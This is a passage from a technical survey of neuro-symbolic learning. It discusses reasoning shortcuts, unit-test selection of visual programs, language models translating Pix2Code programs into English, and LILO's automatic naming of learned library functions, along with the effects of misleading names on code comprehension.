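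Other remedies need no extra labels but remove fewer shortcuts. Requiring the system to redraw the image from its symbols stops it from reading both 3 and 5 as 4, because the symbol 4 would not determine which digit to draw. It doesn't prevent the system from swapping 0 and 1, because the two digits still have different symbols. It also requires a second network to draw the image and is impractical for street scenes, where a pedestrian has to be separated from the background. Processing objects separately required nothing extra in the XOR task, but in photographs it requires another system to find the objects first.

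If some shortcuts remain, the system can still report which symbols are uncertain. A method called bears trains several extractors to fit the labels in different ways. Five to ten extractors are usually enough. In the driving task, their outputs would match for green lights but differ for pedestrians and red lights, so the averaged output would be confident only about green lights. Users can then label only the uncertain symbols.

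The uncertainty has to apply to combinations of symbols, not to each symbol separately. For images of a 1 and a 0, a suitable extractor gives 50% to "1, 0" and 50% to "0, 1", both of which lead to the correct XOR label. If it treats the two digits as independent and gives each a 50% chance of being 1, it also assigns 25% to "1, 1", which leads to the wrong label. Many neuro-symbolic systems assume independence because it speeds up computation, and they tend to assign very high confidence even to wrong symbols. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this assumption by using a single diffusion model to fill in the symbols step by step. It performs about as well as the bears method or better.

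### Which concept learners are exposed

Jiayuan Mao and colleagues introduced the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner in 2019. It learns from images paired with questions and answers. It translates a question such as "What colour is the cube?" into a program, runs the program on its learned representations of the objects, and adjusts those representations when the answer is wrong. The training data doesn't label which objects are red or which are cubes. For this reason, *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) lists it among the systems that may take reasoning shortcuts.

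The risk that such a learner gives right answers from wrong symbols depends on the questions it is trained on. If every question were of the form "Are these two objects the same colour?", the task would be XOR with more values. With eight colours, there would be 40,319 wrong ways to assign the colour names without changing any answer. "What colour is the cube?" and "How many red objects are there?" are much more informative, because a learner that calls blue objects red will soon get one of them wrong. A varied set of questions therefore works like training on several tasks at once.

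Pix2Code is much better protected. Its extractor learns from labelled attributes and doesn't change during the search for programs, so it cannot redefine "cyan" to make a program fit. Marconato and colleagues nevertheless group Pix2Code with systems that learn their rules from data. Without labelled symbols, these systems can take joint reasoning shortcuts, in which the symbols, the rule or both are wrong. Even for AND, a system that swaps 0 and 1 can give correct answers if it learns the rule "neither a nor b is 1".

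If two symbols have each other's names, a few labels can reveal the swap afterwards so that it can be corrected, but they cannot repair an extractor that has merged two symbols into one. Even with labeled symbols, a system can learn the wrong rule, as Pix2Code's program for "three blue objects" illustrates.

A Vision-Language Program gets its symbols from a pretrained model, which doesn't adjust them to fit the answers. Pretraining on huge numbers of captioned images probably helps in some of the same ways as labelling symbols and training on multiple tasks. But Marconato and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which language models had to produce both the symbols and the programs, and they invented poorly grounded symbols that still led to accurate answers.

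### Correct answers from incorrect programs

A wrong program can give the right answer even when its symbols are correct. In visual programming, a language model writes a new program for each question about an image, and the program calls specialist models to find objects or check their properties. In *ViUniT*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined 100 such programs that had answered questions about photographs correctly, and found that about a third of the programs were incorrect. CodeLlama-7B, a small model far weaker than today's, wrote these programs, so the share may be very different for current models.

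One of their examples is the question "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?" A candidate program works like this:

```
plastic = find("plastic")
tables  = find("table")
answer "yes" if either list contains anything, otherwise "no"
```

The program gives the right answer for a photograph of a plastic table, but it would give the same answer for a wooden table, or for a plastic cup with no table in sight.

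Two people with at least three years of Python experience judged the programs. They graded each as correct (0), partially correct (1), incorrect (2) or irrelevant to the question (3). Their average grade was at most 1 for 77% of the programs, a group that the supplement to *ViUniT* (2025) labels "fully correct" even though it can include programs that both judges considered only partially correct. This probably explains why the main text puts the share of incorrect programs at 33% rather than 23%: about ten programs had minor faults, and 23 needed substantial rewriting. (One sentence in the 2024 version gives 33% as the share of correct programs, but this contradicts the abstract and the other figures.)

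The judges often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.59 when the grades were reduced to two categories. The exact share of incorrect programs is therefore uncertain, but the 14% with an average grade of 2 or worse are hard to consider correct.

### Testing programs on generated images

Panagopoulou and colleagues borrow a standard technique from software engineering, the unit test, which runs a piece of code on an input with a known correct output. Their system produces the tests automatically:

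1. A language model reads the question and writes descriptions of possible images, each with the expected answer.
2. The system selects a varied set that covers all the expected answers.
3. An image generator draws the selected descriptions.
4. Each candidate program runs on every image, and the system chooses the program with the highest average score. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a crash -0.1.

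For the plastic tables, the expected answers on five test images were no, yes, no, yes and yes. The program above answered "yes" every time and got three right. Another program, which looked for tables and then checked whether they were plastic, got all five right. An earlier method, *PropTest* (2024), tests properties of the output, such as whether a question about colour gets a colour as its answer. This kind of test cannot distinguish the two programs, because "yes" is the right type of answer to the question.

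Passing all five tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. The winning program has a coding error that none of the five images revealed. For each table it finds, it checks the whole image for a plastic table instead of checking that particular table.

The tests are also unreliable. Three people checked 300 of them and found that the expected answer matched the image in 75% overall, and in only 68% for the photograph questions. The most common reason for a mismatch was that the generator had left out an object. A flawless program would therefore fail about a third of the tests for the photograph questions. The method can still work, because a faulty test affects all candidate programs and the system only has to rank them.

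Using five tests to choose the best of five programs improved the programs behind correct answers. The share with an average grade above 1 fell from 23% to 14%, which *ViUniT* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports in its abstract as a 40% reduction. With 100 programs from each setup, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The fall in clearly incorrect programs, from 14% to 5%, is stronger evidence. The most common fault also changed from wrong logic to missing checks, such as not confirming that a list isn't empty before using its first item.

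The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three data sets. In the columns marked "fallback", an ordinary vision-language or image-matching model answers whenever a program crashes. In the other columns, a crash counts as a wrong answer.

| Method | CodeLlama-7B | CodeLlama-7B, fallback | CodeGemma-7B | CodeGemma-7B, fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 35.12 | 48.32 | 41.33 | 47.41 |
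| Most common answer of five programs | 43.34 | 49.05 | 45.53 | 48.29 |
| Best of five programs by unit tests | 48.67 | 48.67 | 50.59 | 50.63 |

The headline gain of 11.4 points is the difference between the first and last rows without the fallback. With the fallback, the gain is 0.35 points for CodeLlama and 3.2 for CodeGemma, so most of the improvement came from choosing programs that run. Two of the three data sets consist of yes-or-no questions, split evenly between the two answers, and the selected programs scored between 47% and 52% on them, about the same as guessing. The photograph questions provide better evidence. With the fallback, unit tests raised accuracy on them by 4.5 points for CodeLlama and 3.3 for CodeGemma, although taking the most common answer did almost as well for CodeLlama.

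A low score can also be used to reject a program. When a program scored below 0.7, the system discarded it and let the ordinary model answer. This raised accuracy on the photograph questions from about 45%, when the ordinary model was used only after a crash, to 54%. Some of the discarded programs would have answered correctly, but when people inspected 40 programs of this kind, they judged 65% to be unreliable. However, when the ordinary model answers, there is no program to read as an explanation.

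Unit tests can also improve training. Rewarding a language model for every program that gives the right answer also rewards the third of those programs whose logic is wrong. When Panagopoulou and colleagues based the reward on unit tests instead, their models were 1.3 points more accurate on average, even though the method didn't use the correct answers in the training data.

A more recent system, *VisualCoding* (2026), writes one program for a whole family of tasks and repeatedly revises it after running it on labelled examples. It also learns a rule for when to accept the program's answers, and checks that rule by leaving out one training task at a time, which guards against relying too heavily on a single task. But it still judges each answer by whether it matches the label, so a faulty program that gives the right answers on the training examples can pass.

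## GPT-4 and Gemini translate seven programs into English

Only people who can read code can spot a wrong program by reading it, so Wüst and colleagues propose translating the programs into English for everyone else. They gave seven of Pix2Code's programs to two language models from around the start of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and Google's Gemini, and published the sentences the models wrote.

### What the models received

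The prompt begins with the eight numbers that describe an object and a key to the codes for size, colour, shape and material. The instruction is to describe, in one sentence, the pattern that the program detects. Two solved examples follow, and then the program to translate. For "all objects are cyan", that program was:

```
(lambda (#(#(lambda (lambda (forall (lambda (eq? (index $2 $0) $1))))) 5) 7 $0))
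```

This is Pix2Code's raw output, in which 5 means colour, 7 means cyan and the variables are numbered. Each `#` marks a function from the learned library. The prompt doesn't explain the variables or the `#` signs, or define `forall` and `index`, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about such notation in training. The published tables make the task look easier than it was, because they replace the numbered variables with letters and the codes with words such as `color cyan`.

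The solved examples also made the first two of the seven programs easier to translate. The examples are programs for "all objects have the shape sphere" and "all objects have the color brown". The program for brown differs from the one for cyan only in having a 2 instead of a 7. A model could therefore translate the first two programs by copying a solved example and looking up a code. The other five combine two conditions or count objects, which neither example does.

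### Seven programs and fourteen sentences

The codes in the table below follow from the tidied programs and the key. For instance, `6 0` stands for position 6 (shape) and value 0 (cube).

| What the program tests | Codes | GPT-4-turbo | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cyan | 5 7 | "All objects are cyan in color." | "All objects have the color cyan." |
| All cubes | 6 0 | "All objects are cubes." | "All objects have the shape cube." |
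| All spheres and all purple | 6 1, 5 6 | "All objects are spheres and all objects are purple." | "All objects are spheres and purple." |
| All cubes or all brown | 6 0, 5 2 | "All objects are either cubes or all objects are brown." | "All objects are either cubes and made of rubber or are brown." |
| All small, and at least one purple | 4 0, 6 5 | "All objects are small in size, and there is at least one purple object." | "All objects are small and there exists a green object." |
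| Exactly three gray | 5, 0, 3 | "There are three objects that are gray." | "All objects have size large." |
| More than two blue | 5, 1, 2 | "There are more than two objects that are blue in color." | "There are more than 2 objects with size large." |

GPT-4's sentences are all acceptable, and five match their programs exactly. The one about cubes and brown objects is ambiguous, and the one about gray objects doesn't make clear whether there may be a fourth gray object.

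Gemini's first three sentences are correct and the other four are wrong. One scene is enough to expose each mistake:

| What the program tests | Scene | Program | Gemini's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cubes or all brown | Two gray metal cubes | True | False |
| All small, and at least one purple | Two small purple spheres | True | False |
| Exactly three gray | Three small gray cubes | True | False |
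| More than two blue | Three small blue cubes | True | False |

The sentence for the program about gray objects mentions size instead of colour and "all" instead of three. It is true of a scene of large red cubes, which the program rejects. Yet all four sentences are fluent and mention attributes that the objects have, so a reader without the programs would have no reason to doubt them.

Wüst and colleagues cite the Gemini table as showing that other language models can also do the translation, but don't comment on its errors. Four of the seven sentences are wrong, so the table is better evidence that each new model needs checking. It doesn't establish that GPT-4-turbo was the better translator. If the two models were equally prone to error, four errors would all fall on the same model one time in eight. The comparison also relies on only one published sentence per program from each model.

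### Codes with more than one meaning

Gemini may have looked up some codes in the wrong part of the key. The number 0 means "cube" as a shape but "rubber" as a material, and Gemini's sentence about cubes also mentions rubber. The number 1 means "blue" as a colour but "large" as a size, which would explain the last sentence.

The same explanation fits Gemini's translation of the purple object as green. In both solved examples, the position comes before the value, as in `5 2` for brown. This program reverses the order, so purple is `6 5`, where 6 is the value and 5 is the position for colour. If Gemini expected the usual order, it would have read 5 as the value, which is green in the list of colours.

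The explanation fails for the gray objects. If Gemini had looked up gray's number, 0, among the sizes, it would have written "small", but it wrote "large". It also left out the number three. "All objects have size large" has the same form as the answers in the two solved examples, so Gemini may have reused that form when it couldn't follow the program.

This is a hypothesis, but it would be easy to test. Gemini could translate the tidied programs, which have no codes to look up. If the errors persisted, the problem would lie in reading the logic. Another test would be to switch the codes to the numbering that Wüst and colleagues introduced when they deleted cyan from the library. There, blue is 3, large is 1, cube is 9 and rubber is 12, so those mix-ups should disappear. Gemini might still get purple wrong, because 5 would still be the position of colour and would now also mean yellow.

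### "All" and "or"

GPT-4's fourth sentence is harder to judge, because the English itself is unclear. It could express either of these rules:

```
A:  or (forall object: cube) (forall object: brown)
B:  forall object: (or cube brown)
```

Pix2Code's program computes rule A. Suppose a scene contains a gray cube and a brown sphere. Rule A returns false because the objects are neither all cubes nor all brown. Rule B returns true because each object is either a cube or brown.

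The sentence is ambiguous in scope because "or" could join two statements about all the objects or two properties of each object. GPT-4 repeats "all objects", which suggests rule A, but puts "either" after the first "are", which suggests rule B. Moving "either" to the start would remove most of the doubt: "Either all objects are cubes or all objects are brown." Gemini's version reads most naturally as rule B, so it would be wrong even without its mention of rubber.

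The word "either" is also ambiguous. The program's `or` returns true if at least one part is true, so it accepts a scene of brown cubes. Some readers take "either ... or" to rule out both, and would expect the program to reject that scene. Adding "or both" prevents this misreading.

The first problem doesn't arise with "and". Gemini's shorter version of the third program keeps its meaning, because "all objects are spheres and all objects are purple" is true of exactly the same scenes as "every object is a purple sphere". For statements about "some" object, shortening is safe with "or" but not with "and". "Some object is a cube or some object is brown" means the same as "some object is a cube or brown". But "some object is a cube and some object is brown" is true of the gray cube and brown sphere, while "some object is a brown cube" is false. A translator that shortens sentences by deleting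 repeated words will therefore preserve the meaning of some programs and change the meaning of others.

Even a capable model may fail to detect that a sentence has several readings. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tests this by having ChatGPT translate five ambiguous English sentences into a formal language for conditions over time. ChatGPT recovered some valid readings, missed others, and added formulas that the sentences do not support. Its main mistake was tying a condition to the wrong point in time. The result comes from one prompt and may not hold for others.

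### "Three", and rules nobody intended

Numbers are ambiguous in another way. The program for gray objects uses `eq?`, so it returns true for three gray objects and false for four. "There are three objects that are gray" can mean exactly three, but many people would also accept it as true of a scene with four, so "exactly three" would match the program more closely.

The intended concepts also use "three" loosely. For "there are three gray objects", Pix2Code found a program that tests for exactly three, but for a concept that requires "three other objects that are blue", it found one that tests for more than two. GPT-4 followed the code of the second program and wrote "more than two", although a model that went by the wording of the concepts could easily have used "three" in both translations.

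That sentence about blue objects is an exact translation of a wrong program, which leaves out the fourth object in the intended concept. A fair test of translation therefore has to compare the sentence with the program. Comparing it with the intended concept would mark GPT-4's correct translation wrong, and would favor a model that guessed the concept and wrote that down, even though its sentence would hide the program's error.

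*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) contains a checklist for a language model that judges translations from English into logic. The checklist also suits translations in the opposite direction. The judge checks whether each property belongs to the right object, what words such as "not", "all" and "some" apply to, and whether every number is correct. Missing content counts separately. Gemini's sentence about gray objects would fail on both the quantifier and the number.

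### How newer models describe code

There seems to be no published test of models from 2025 or 2026 translating visual concept programs into English. The closest evidence comes from ordinary code and logical formulas.

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's description changes when the code does. They took 50 short Python programs written by people and made three altered versions of each, every version with one small change, such as a different number or comparison. A model then explained the original and the altered version in plain English, in separate sessions. The model passed if a person could identify the change by comparing the two explanations.

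| Kind of change | GPT-4 (November 2023) | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A number or other value | 58% | 92% |
| A comparison or other operator | 44% | 88% |
| A statement removed, repeated or moved | 46% | 76% |
| All 150 changes | 49.3% | 85.3% |

The GPT-4 version in this test was an early GPT-4-turbo, so the comparison gives some idea of the progress since the Pix2Code translations. Some of the remaining failures are explanations too general to mention the changed detail, which makes them incomplete rather than false. The others describe what the code would normally do. For example, when Khatib and colleagues changed a function to return the last element of a list instead of the smallest, GPT-4 still said it returned the smallest.

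The second kind is more dangerous for concept programs. If a learned program differs slightly from a familiar rule, a model may describe the familiar rule, and the reader will not discover the difference. In more than 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2 passed, it still called the changed code a bug or otherwise flagged it as wrong. Such a warning is helpful for a broken sorting function, but nothing in a concept program's code shows whether "more than two blue objects" is the intended rule.

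These were mostly single functions. On a separate, harder set of programs, written largely by GPT-4 itself, GPT-4 scored 76.5% for single functions and 17.3% for programs that run several tasks at once. Khatib and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 on this set. Concept programs are short, so the single-function results are more relevant.

Pix2Code's raw programs also lack meaningful names. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) removed the names from code and compared language models' descriptions before and after. GPT-4o's score for describing whole classes with informative names, such as `MinesweeperGame`, fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Without the names, it described the code line by line and did not recognise the game. For short solutions to programming puzzles, whose names were already uninformative, none of the four models lost more than 5.6 points. GPT-4o graded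 all the descriptions, including its own, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain.

Pix2Code's programs are similar in length to the puzzle solutions and also lack names. But a puzzle solution often follows a well-known method that a model can recognise, while the meaning of `5 7` depends entirely on the key in the prompt.

### How newer models describe logic

Translating from a formal language into English should be easier than the reverse. *AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for turning mathematics into computer-checkable form, explains that a formal statement contains every condition, so the translator only has to express what is there, whereas English often leaves out conditions that the translator then has to guess. When translations into English fail, they usually omit something or gradually change the meaning. Gemini's "green" does neither, but Pix2Code's programs are not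 fully self-contained, because the meanings of their codes are in a separate key.

In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated logic puzzles as formulas and had a recent model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, translate them into English, for example as rules about which students may graduate. They told the model to use openings such as "For every student", which make the scope of "all" easier to see. They expected some errors, so they used an automatic check to reject puzzles whose answer had changed in translation.

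Other models then attempted the 2,880 puzzles that passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a successor to the model that mistranslated purple as "green", answered 99.0% correctly. The correct answers come from the original formulas, so this score would be hard to reach if many of the English versions had a different meaning. This is good evidence that recent models can write and read precise English about "all", "some", "and" and "or", at least once faulty translations are removed. But accuracy depended heavily on reasoning for GPT-5.4, which scored 97.4% with high reasoning effort and 60.3% with reasoning switched off.

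Small models are much less reliable. Jia (2026), in *FOL2NS*, trained T5, a language model far smaller than today's leading ones, to turn formulas into sentences. Nearly all the sentences were grammatical, but for the more complex formulas, fewer than half fully preserved the logic. The model often simplified nested statements and wrote "or" for `xor`. Writing "or" for `xor` would also mistranslate a Vision-Language Program for "a dog or a car, but not both".

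One of Jia's illustrations contains this kind of error. Part of the formula means that every chef either doesn't live in the zone or isn't thoughtful. In the English version, the chef "neither lives in the zone nor is thoughtful". A thoughtless chef who lives in the zone satisfies the formula but not the English sentence.

Long formulas were still a problem for the leading models of 2024. In *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) had 17 models translate formulas into English and back. For logical formulas with more than 20 operators, no model preserved the meaning more than half the time. The models often misplaced brackets, which changes what "and", "or" and "not" apply to. Failures could occur in either direction, so the figure doesn't show how often the English was wrong. Pix2Code's seven examples are also much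 simpler, with at most seven function calls each.

### Translation by fixed rules

For programs this simple, a language model may be unnecessary. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) describes the step from formula to English as fairly straightforward, and possible with a simple grammar. *Distilling Neuro-Symbolic Programs into 3D Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses fixed templates to turn programs about three-dimensional scenes into English steps. Templates for Pix2Code might look like this:

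```
forall ... value             every object is [value]
exists ... value             at least one object is [value]
eq? (count ... value) n      exactly n objects are [value]
gt? (count ... value) n      more than n objects are [value]
and P Q                      both are true: (a) P; (b) Q
or P Q                       at least one is true: (a) P; (b) Q
```

These six templates cover all seven programs. The fourth program would become "At least one is true: (a) every object is a cube; (b) every object is brown." This sentence is clumsy, but it clearly means rule A. The same program also always gives the same sentence. A template can contain a mistake too, but correcting it corrects every sentence that uses it.

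The drawback is that somebody has to write the templates. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) considers the same choice for logical formulas and notes that a language model is more flexible but adds another possible source of error. Pix2Code's language also has functions such as `fold`, which works through a list while updating a running result. A template for `fold` would correctly describe each step but not what the steps achieve together.

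*InteracSPARQL* (2025) combines the two methods for database queries. Fixed rules first produce an explanation from the query's structure, and a language model then makes it easier to read. If concept programs were translated this way, the model would no longer need to look up codes or interpret numbered variables. It could still introduce an error while improving the style, for example by shortening the clumsy sentence above to "all objects are cubes or brown".

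## LILO: a language model names and documents learned functions

As a learner's library grows, it gains functions that nobody has written a template for. Pix2Code labels them only with numbers, such as `f8`, so a reader can't tell from the label what a function does. *LILO*, by Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), was the first full attempt to solve this problem by having a language model name and describe each learned function. It was presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

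A name such as `all_purple` is a paraphrase of the function, written inside the program. The program would return the same answers if the function were called `all_green`. A wrong name can therefore affect accuracy only if something reads the names while writing new programs, as a language model does in LILO.

### Search, compress, document

LILO learns from tasks that have example inputs and outputs and a short English description, such as "find the small red thing". It works in rounds of three steps:

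1. **Search.** Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, receives the library, some solved tasks with their programs, and the description of an unsolved task. It writes up to 16 candidate programs, and LILO keeps those that produce the right output for every example. A slower, systematic search like DreamCoder's then looks for more solutions.
2. **Compression.** An algorithm called Stitch finds fragments that recur in the solutions and turns up to ten of them into functions with names such as `fn_42`.
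3. **Documentation.** A step called AutoDoc shows GPT-3.5-turbo the code of each function, along with up to ten programs that use it and the descriptions of the tasks they solve. The model returns a name and a description.

AutoDoc handles the functions one at a time, and each prompt includes the names chosen so far. After naming one function `vowel_regex`, it could use the `(not vowel_regex)` in a later function to name that function `replace_consonant_with_substring`.

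The task descriptions give AutoDoc information that Pix2Code never receives. But they describe what a program was supposed to do, so AutoDoc may name a function after that purpose even if the code does not achieve it.

### How Stitch shortens programs

Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, introduce Stitch with three small programs that share a pattern:

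```
Before:
  (λ (x)  (+ 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2)))
  (λ (xs) (map (λ (x) (+ 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x)))) xs))
  (λ (x)  (* 2 (+ 3 (* x (+ 2 1)))))

New function:
  fn0 = (λ (a b) (+ 3 (* a b)))

After:
  (λ (x)  (fn0 (+ 2 4) 2))
  (λ (xs) (map (λ (x) (fn0 4 (+ 3 x))) xs))
  (λ (x)  (* 2 (fn0 x (+ 2 1))))
```

Each program multiplies two values and adds 3, so `fn0` defines this calculation once for all of them. Like DreamCoder, Stitch searches for the function that most reduces the combined length of the library and the programs.

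Not counting the λs and the variables they introduce, the three programs shrink from 25 symbols to 19. The definition of `fn0` adds five, so the net saving is one symbol. Each further use of `fn0` would save two more.

Stitch builds candidates from the outside in, leaving holes for unfinished parts, such as `??` in `(+ 3 ??)`. Filling a hole can never make a candidate match in more places, so the code it currently matches limits how much any finished version could save. Stitch drops a candidate if this limit is below the best saving found so far. This makes Stitch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method. *Twitch* (2026) uses Stitch to find reusable patterns in mathematical proofs.

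Stitch is faster partly because it compares code as written. DreamCoder also considers other ways of writing each program, about 10<sup>14</sup> in one example from Ellis and colleagues, so it can find shared patterns that are not visible in the original code. If a learner has written the same idea in two ways, Stitch may produce two functions for it.

Compression also selects fragments that are long and frequent, whether or not they are meaningful. Some don't match any concept that people have a word for, so the best available name is a list of steps. For example, one of LILO's drawing functions is called `pen_forward_rotate_move_pen_forward_rotate`.

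Grand and colleagues also tried using GPT-4 for the compression, but only 19% of its functions were valid code, and they achieved almost no compression. A later system, Librarian, had more success using language models to build libraries. It reduced a measure of total code length by 47% on sets of competition programs (*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, 2025).

### What the names added to the scores

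The three test domains are string editing, scene reasoning and drawing. Scene reasoning uses questions and instructions about CLEVR scenes, which contain rendered solids like those in CURI. The programs run on ready-made object lists, so there are no extraction errors. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs. The version of DreamCoder in the comparison also uses the task descriptions, and its compressor is Stitch.

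| System | String editing | CLEVR scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and systematic search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |
| LILO without systematic search | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| LILO without systematic search or AutoDoc | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |

LILO has the highest average in every domain. On CLEVR, however, it leads DreamCoder by about two of the 103 test tasks and the version with no library by less than one.

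The learned functions are clearly useful on CLEVR. When Grand and colleagues switched off the language model and ran only the systematic search, it solved 29.1% of tasks with the original primitives, 91.6% with DreamCoder's library and 92.6% with LILO's. The search doesn't use the functions' names, so the improvement comes from their code alone.

The last two rows show how much the names helped. AutoDoc added 9.7 points in string editing and nothing in drawing. On CLEVR it added 2.3 points, but the standard deviation between runs was more than eight. Even with names, the language model did worse with the library than without it. In string editing, the numbered functions had lowered its score by 22.9 points, and AutoDoc recovered less than half of that.

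Grand and colleagues did not test the complete system without AutoDoc, so AutoDoc's contribution to LILO's best scores is unknown. The scores also don't show that the model reused functions because of their names. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined two other systems, TroVE and LEGO-Prover, and found that neither directly reused what it had learned, although their developers had credited the systems' success to learned libraries.

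### Good names and bad ones

These examples come from the best LILO run in each domain:

| Function | What the code does | AutoDoc's name |
|---|---|---|
| `fn_42` | Matches a, e, i, o or u | `vowel_regex` |
| `fn_62` | Keeps the rubber objects | `filter_objects_by_rubber_material` |
| `fn_60` | Keeps the metal objects | `filter_objects_by_material` |
| `fn_27` | Draws a polygon | `turtle_loop_move_rotate` |
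| `fn_34` | Draws a polygon with sides two units long | `double_length_loop_move_rotate` |

The first two names are as good as a programmer's. The name for `fn_60` leaves out the one fact that matters. Its description promises objects of "the specified material", but the function has no input for specifying one. With variables tidied, LILO's program for "find the small metal cylinder" is:

```
(filter_objects_by_small_size
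  (filter_objects_by_material
    (filter_objects_by_shape cylinder scene)))
```

The word "metal" is missing, and a reader can recover it only by opening the definition.

Grand and colleagues themselves point out the two drawing functions. The name of `fn_27` lists the turtle's movements without mentioning polygons. `fn_34` is wrongly described as doubling the length with each step, when the length stays the same.

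One misreading can cause errors in many of a library's descriptions. In LILO's string-editing language, `'.'` stands for any letter, but AutoDoc treated it as a full stop. Six of the ten descriptions in that library wrongly mention text "separated by periods".

The CLEVR library contains a less visible error. It has two functions for selecting objects by colour, `filter_by_color` and `filter_objects_by_color`, with identical descriptions: "Returns a list of objects in the input list that have the specified color." In pseudo-code, they work like this:

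```
filter_by_color(colour, objects):
    result = empty list
    for each x in objects:
        if x has the colour, add x to result

filter_objects_by_color(colour, objects):
    result = objects
    for each x in objects:
        in result, replace everything that lacks the colour with x
```

Suppose the scene contains a single green cube and the colour is red. The first function correctly returns an empty list. The second replaces the green cube with itself and returns it as a red object. Tasks such as "find the gray rubber thing" cannot expose the fault if every example scene contains something gray.

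Another function, `count_remaining_objects_by_color_and_shape`, calls the faulty one. LILO uses it for questions such as "if you removed the cyan cylinders, how many cylinders would be left?" For a scene with one green cylinder, the code returns zero instead of one, and the function names don't reveal the error.

### What a wrong name costs

A function's name lets readers skip its definition, so they may not notice when the name is wrong. Many AI agents cannot read the definition at all. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) explains that agents using MCP, a common standard for connecting models to software tools, choose a tool by its name, description and input format without seeing its code.

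Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, measured how much names can mislead a model that does see the code. Four older models chose which of two descriptions matched a piece of code. One version of the code used neutral placeholders such as `func0`, and another used names taken from the code that the wrong description was written for.

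| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models scored almost as well without informative names, but misleading names lowered their scores by at least 20 points. This suggests that `fn_60` would be a safer label than a misleading name. Names had little effect in a control task where the models had to identify a variable's type, because nearby code was enough to determine it.

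Misleading names may affect people less than language models, at least when people have to work through the code. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared small language models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study on predicting the output of short functions. The students were right 40.5% of the time with the original names, 38.7% with meaningless ones and 38.0% with misleading ones. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model fell from 63.8% with the original names to 51.8% with misleading ones. But the students could see the whole function, whereas someone reading a concept program usually sees only the call.

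Wrong descriptions can hurt a model's performance more than wrong names. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026), gpt-oss-20B had to implement six algorithms from descriptions. When the description was correct, the model succeeded 85% to 92% of the time, whether the name was right, wrong or missing. It succeeded 13% of the time with a moderately corrupted description and never with a severely corrupted one. LILO's ablation removed names and descriptions together, so some of the benefit that seems to come from names may come from descriptions.

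Mistakes in a shared library affect every program that relies on it. In *From Abstraction to Action* (2026), language models wrote their own documented libraries for tasks on a board. One library wrongly treated the board as a rectangular grid, and the model did worse with it than with no library.

### Testing names against behaviour

LILO checks names only lightly. AutoDoc requires a fixed format and an unused name, and it lets the model return `null` if it can't think of a good one, though the model never did. Grand and colleagues also compared solve rates and inspected the libraries by eye. For future work, they suggest verification methods and self-consistency, which means generating several answers and looking for agreement. Self-consistency would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time, and the model might make such a mistake with `'.'`.

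Telling a model to check the names may not work either. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 scrambled JavaScript containing wrong names, such as `attraction` for a force that repels. The model corrected wrong names in readable code, but kept them in all 13 ordinary attempts to unscramble the two test programs. In 15 of 17 runs on one program, it wrote a correct comment beside a wrong name. Telling it to verify the names made no difference in 12 runs. When asked instead to write a fresh implementation, it kept the wrong names in at most one run out of five. The study is small, but it suggests that a model should name a function afresh rather than review an existing name. LILO already does some of this, because it rebuilds and renames its library in every round.

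Research on function naming often scores a name by how many words it shares with the name a programmer chose. *Understanding before Naming! Enhancing LLM-based Method Name Prediction with Code Summarization* (2026) criticises this measure because it often disagrees with human judgment. By word overlap, `filter_objects_by_material` would score well against `filter_objects_by_metal_material`. In *Beyond Text Matching* (2026), people instead rate how faithfully a name reflects the code on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings are closer to what matters, but the raters could miss the fault in `filter_objects_by_color` as easily as any other reader.

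Running the code is a stronger test. *CASCADE* (2026) describes a system in which a language model lists a function's documented behaviour, writes tests for it and runs them on the function. One obvious test for the description "objects that have the specified color" is a scene with no object of that colour, and `filter_objects_by_color` would fail it. Someone would still have to decide whether to correct the code or the description.

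*METAMON* (2025) records what the code does in a set of tests, then uses a language model to judge whether the documentation agrees. Its precision was 0.72 and its recall 0.48, so it missed about half of the mismatches. Documentary, the system in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026), also repairs descriptions by rewriting each one until a model can regenerate equivalent code from it.

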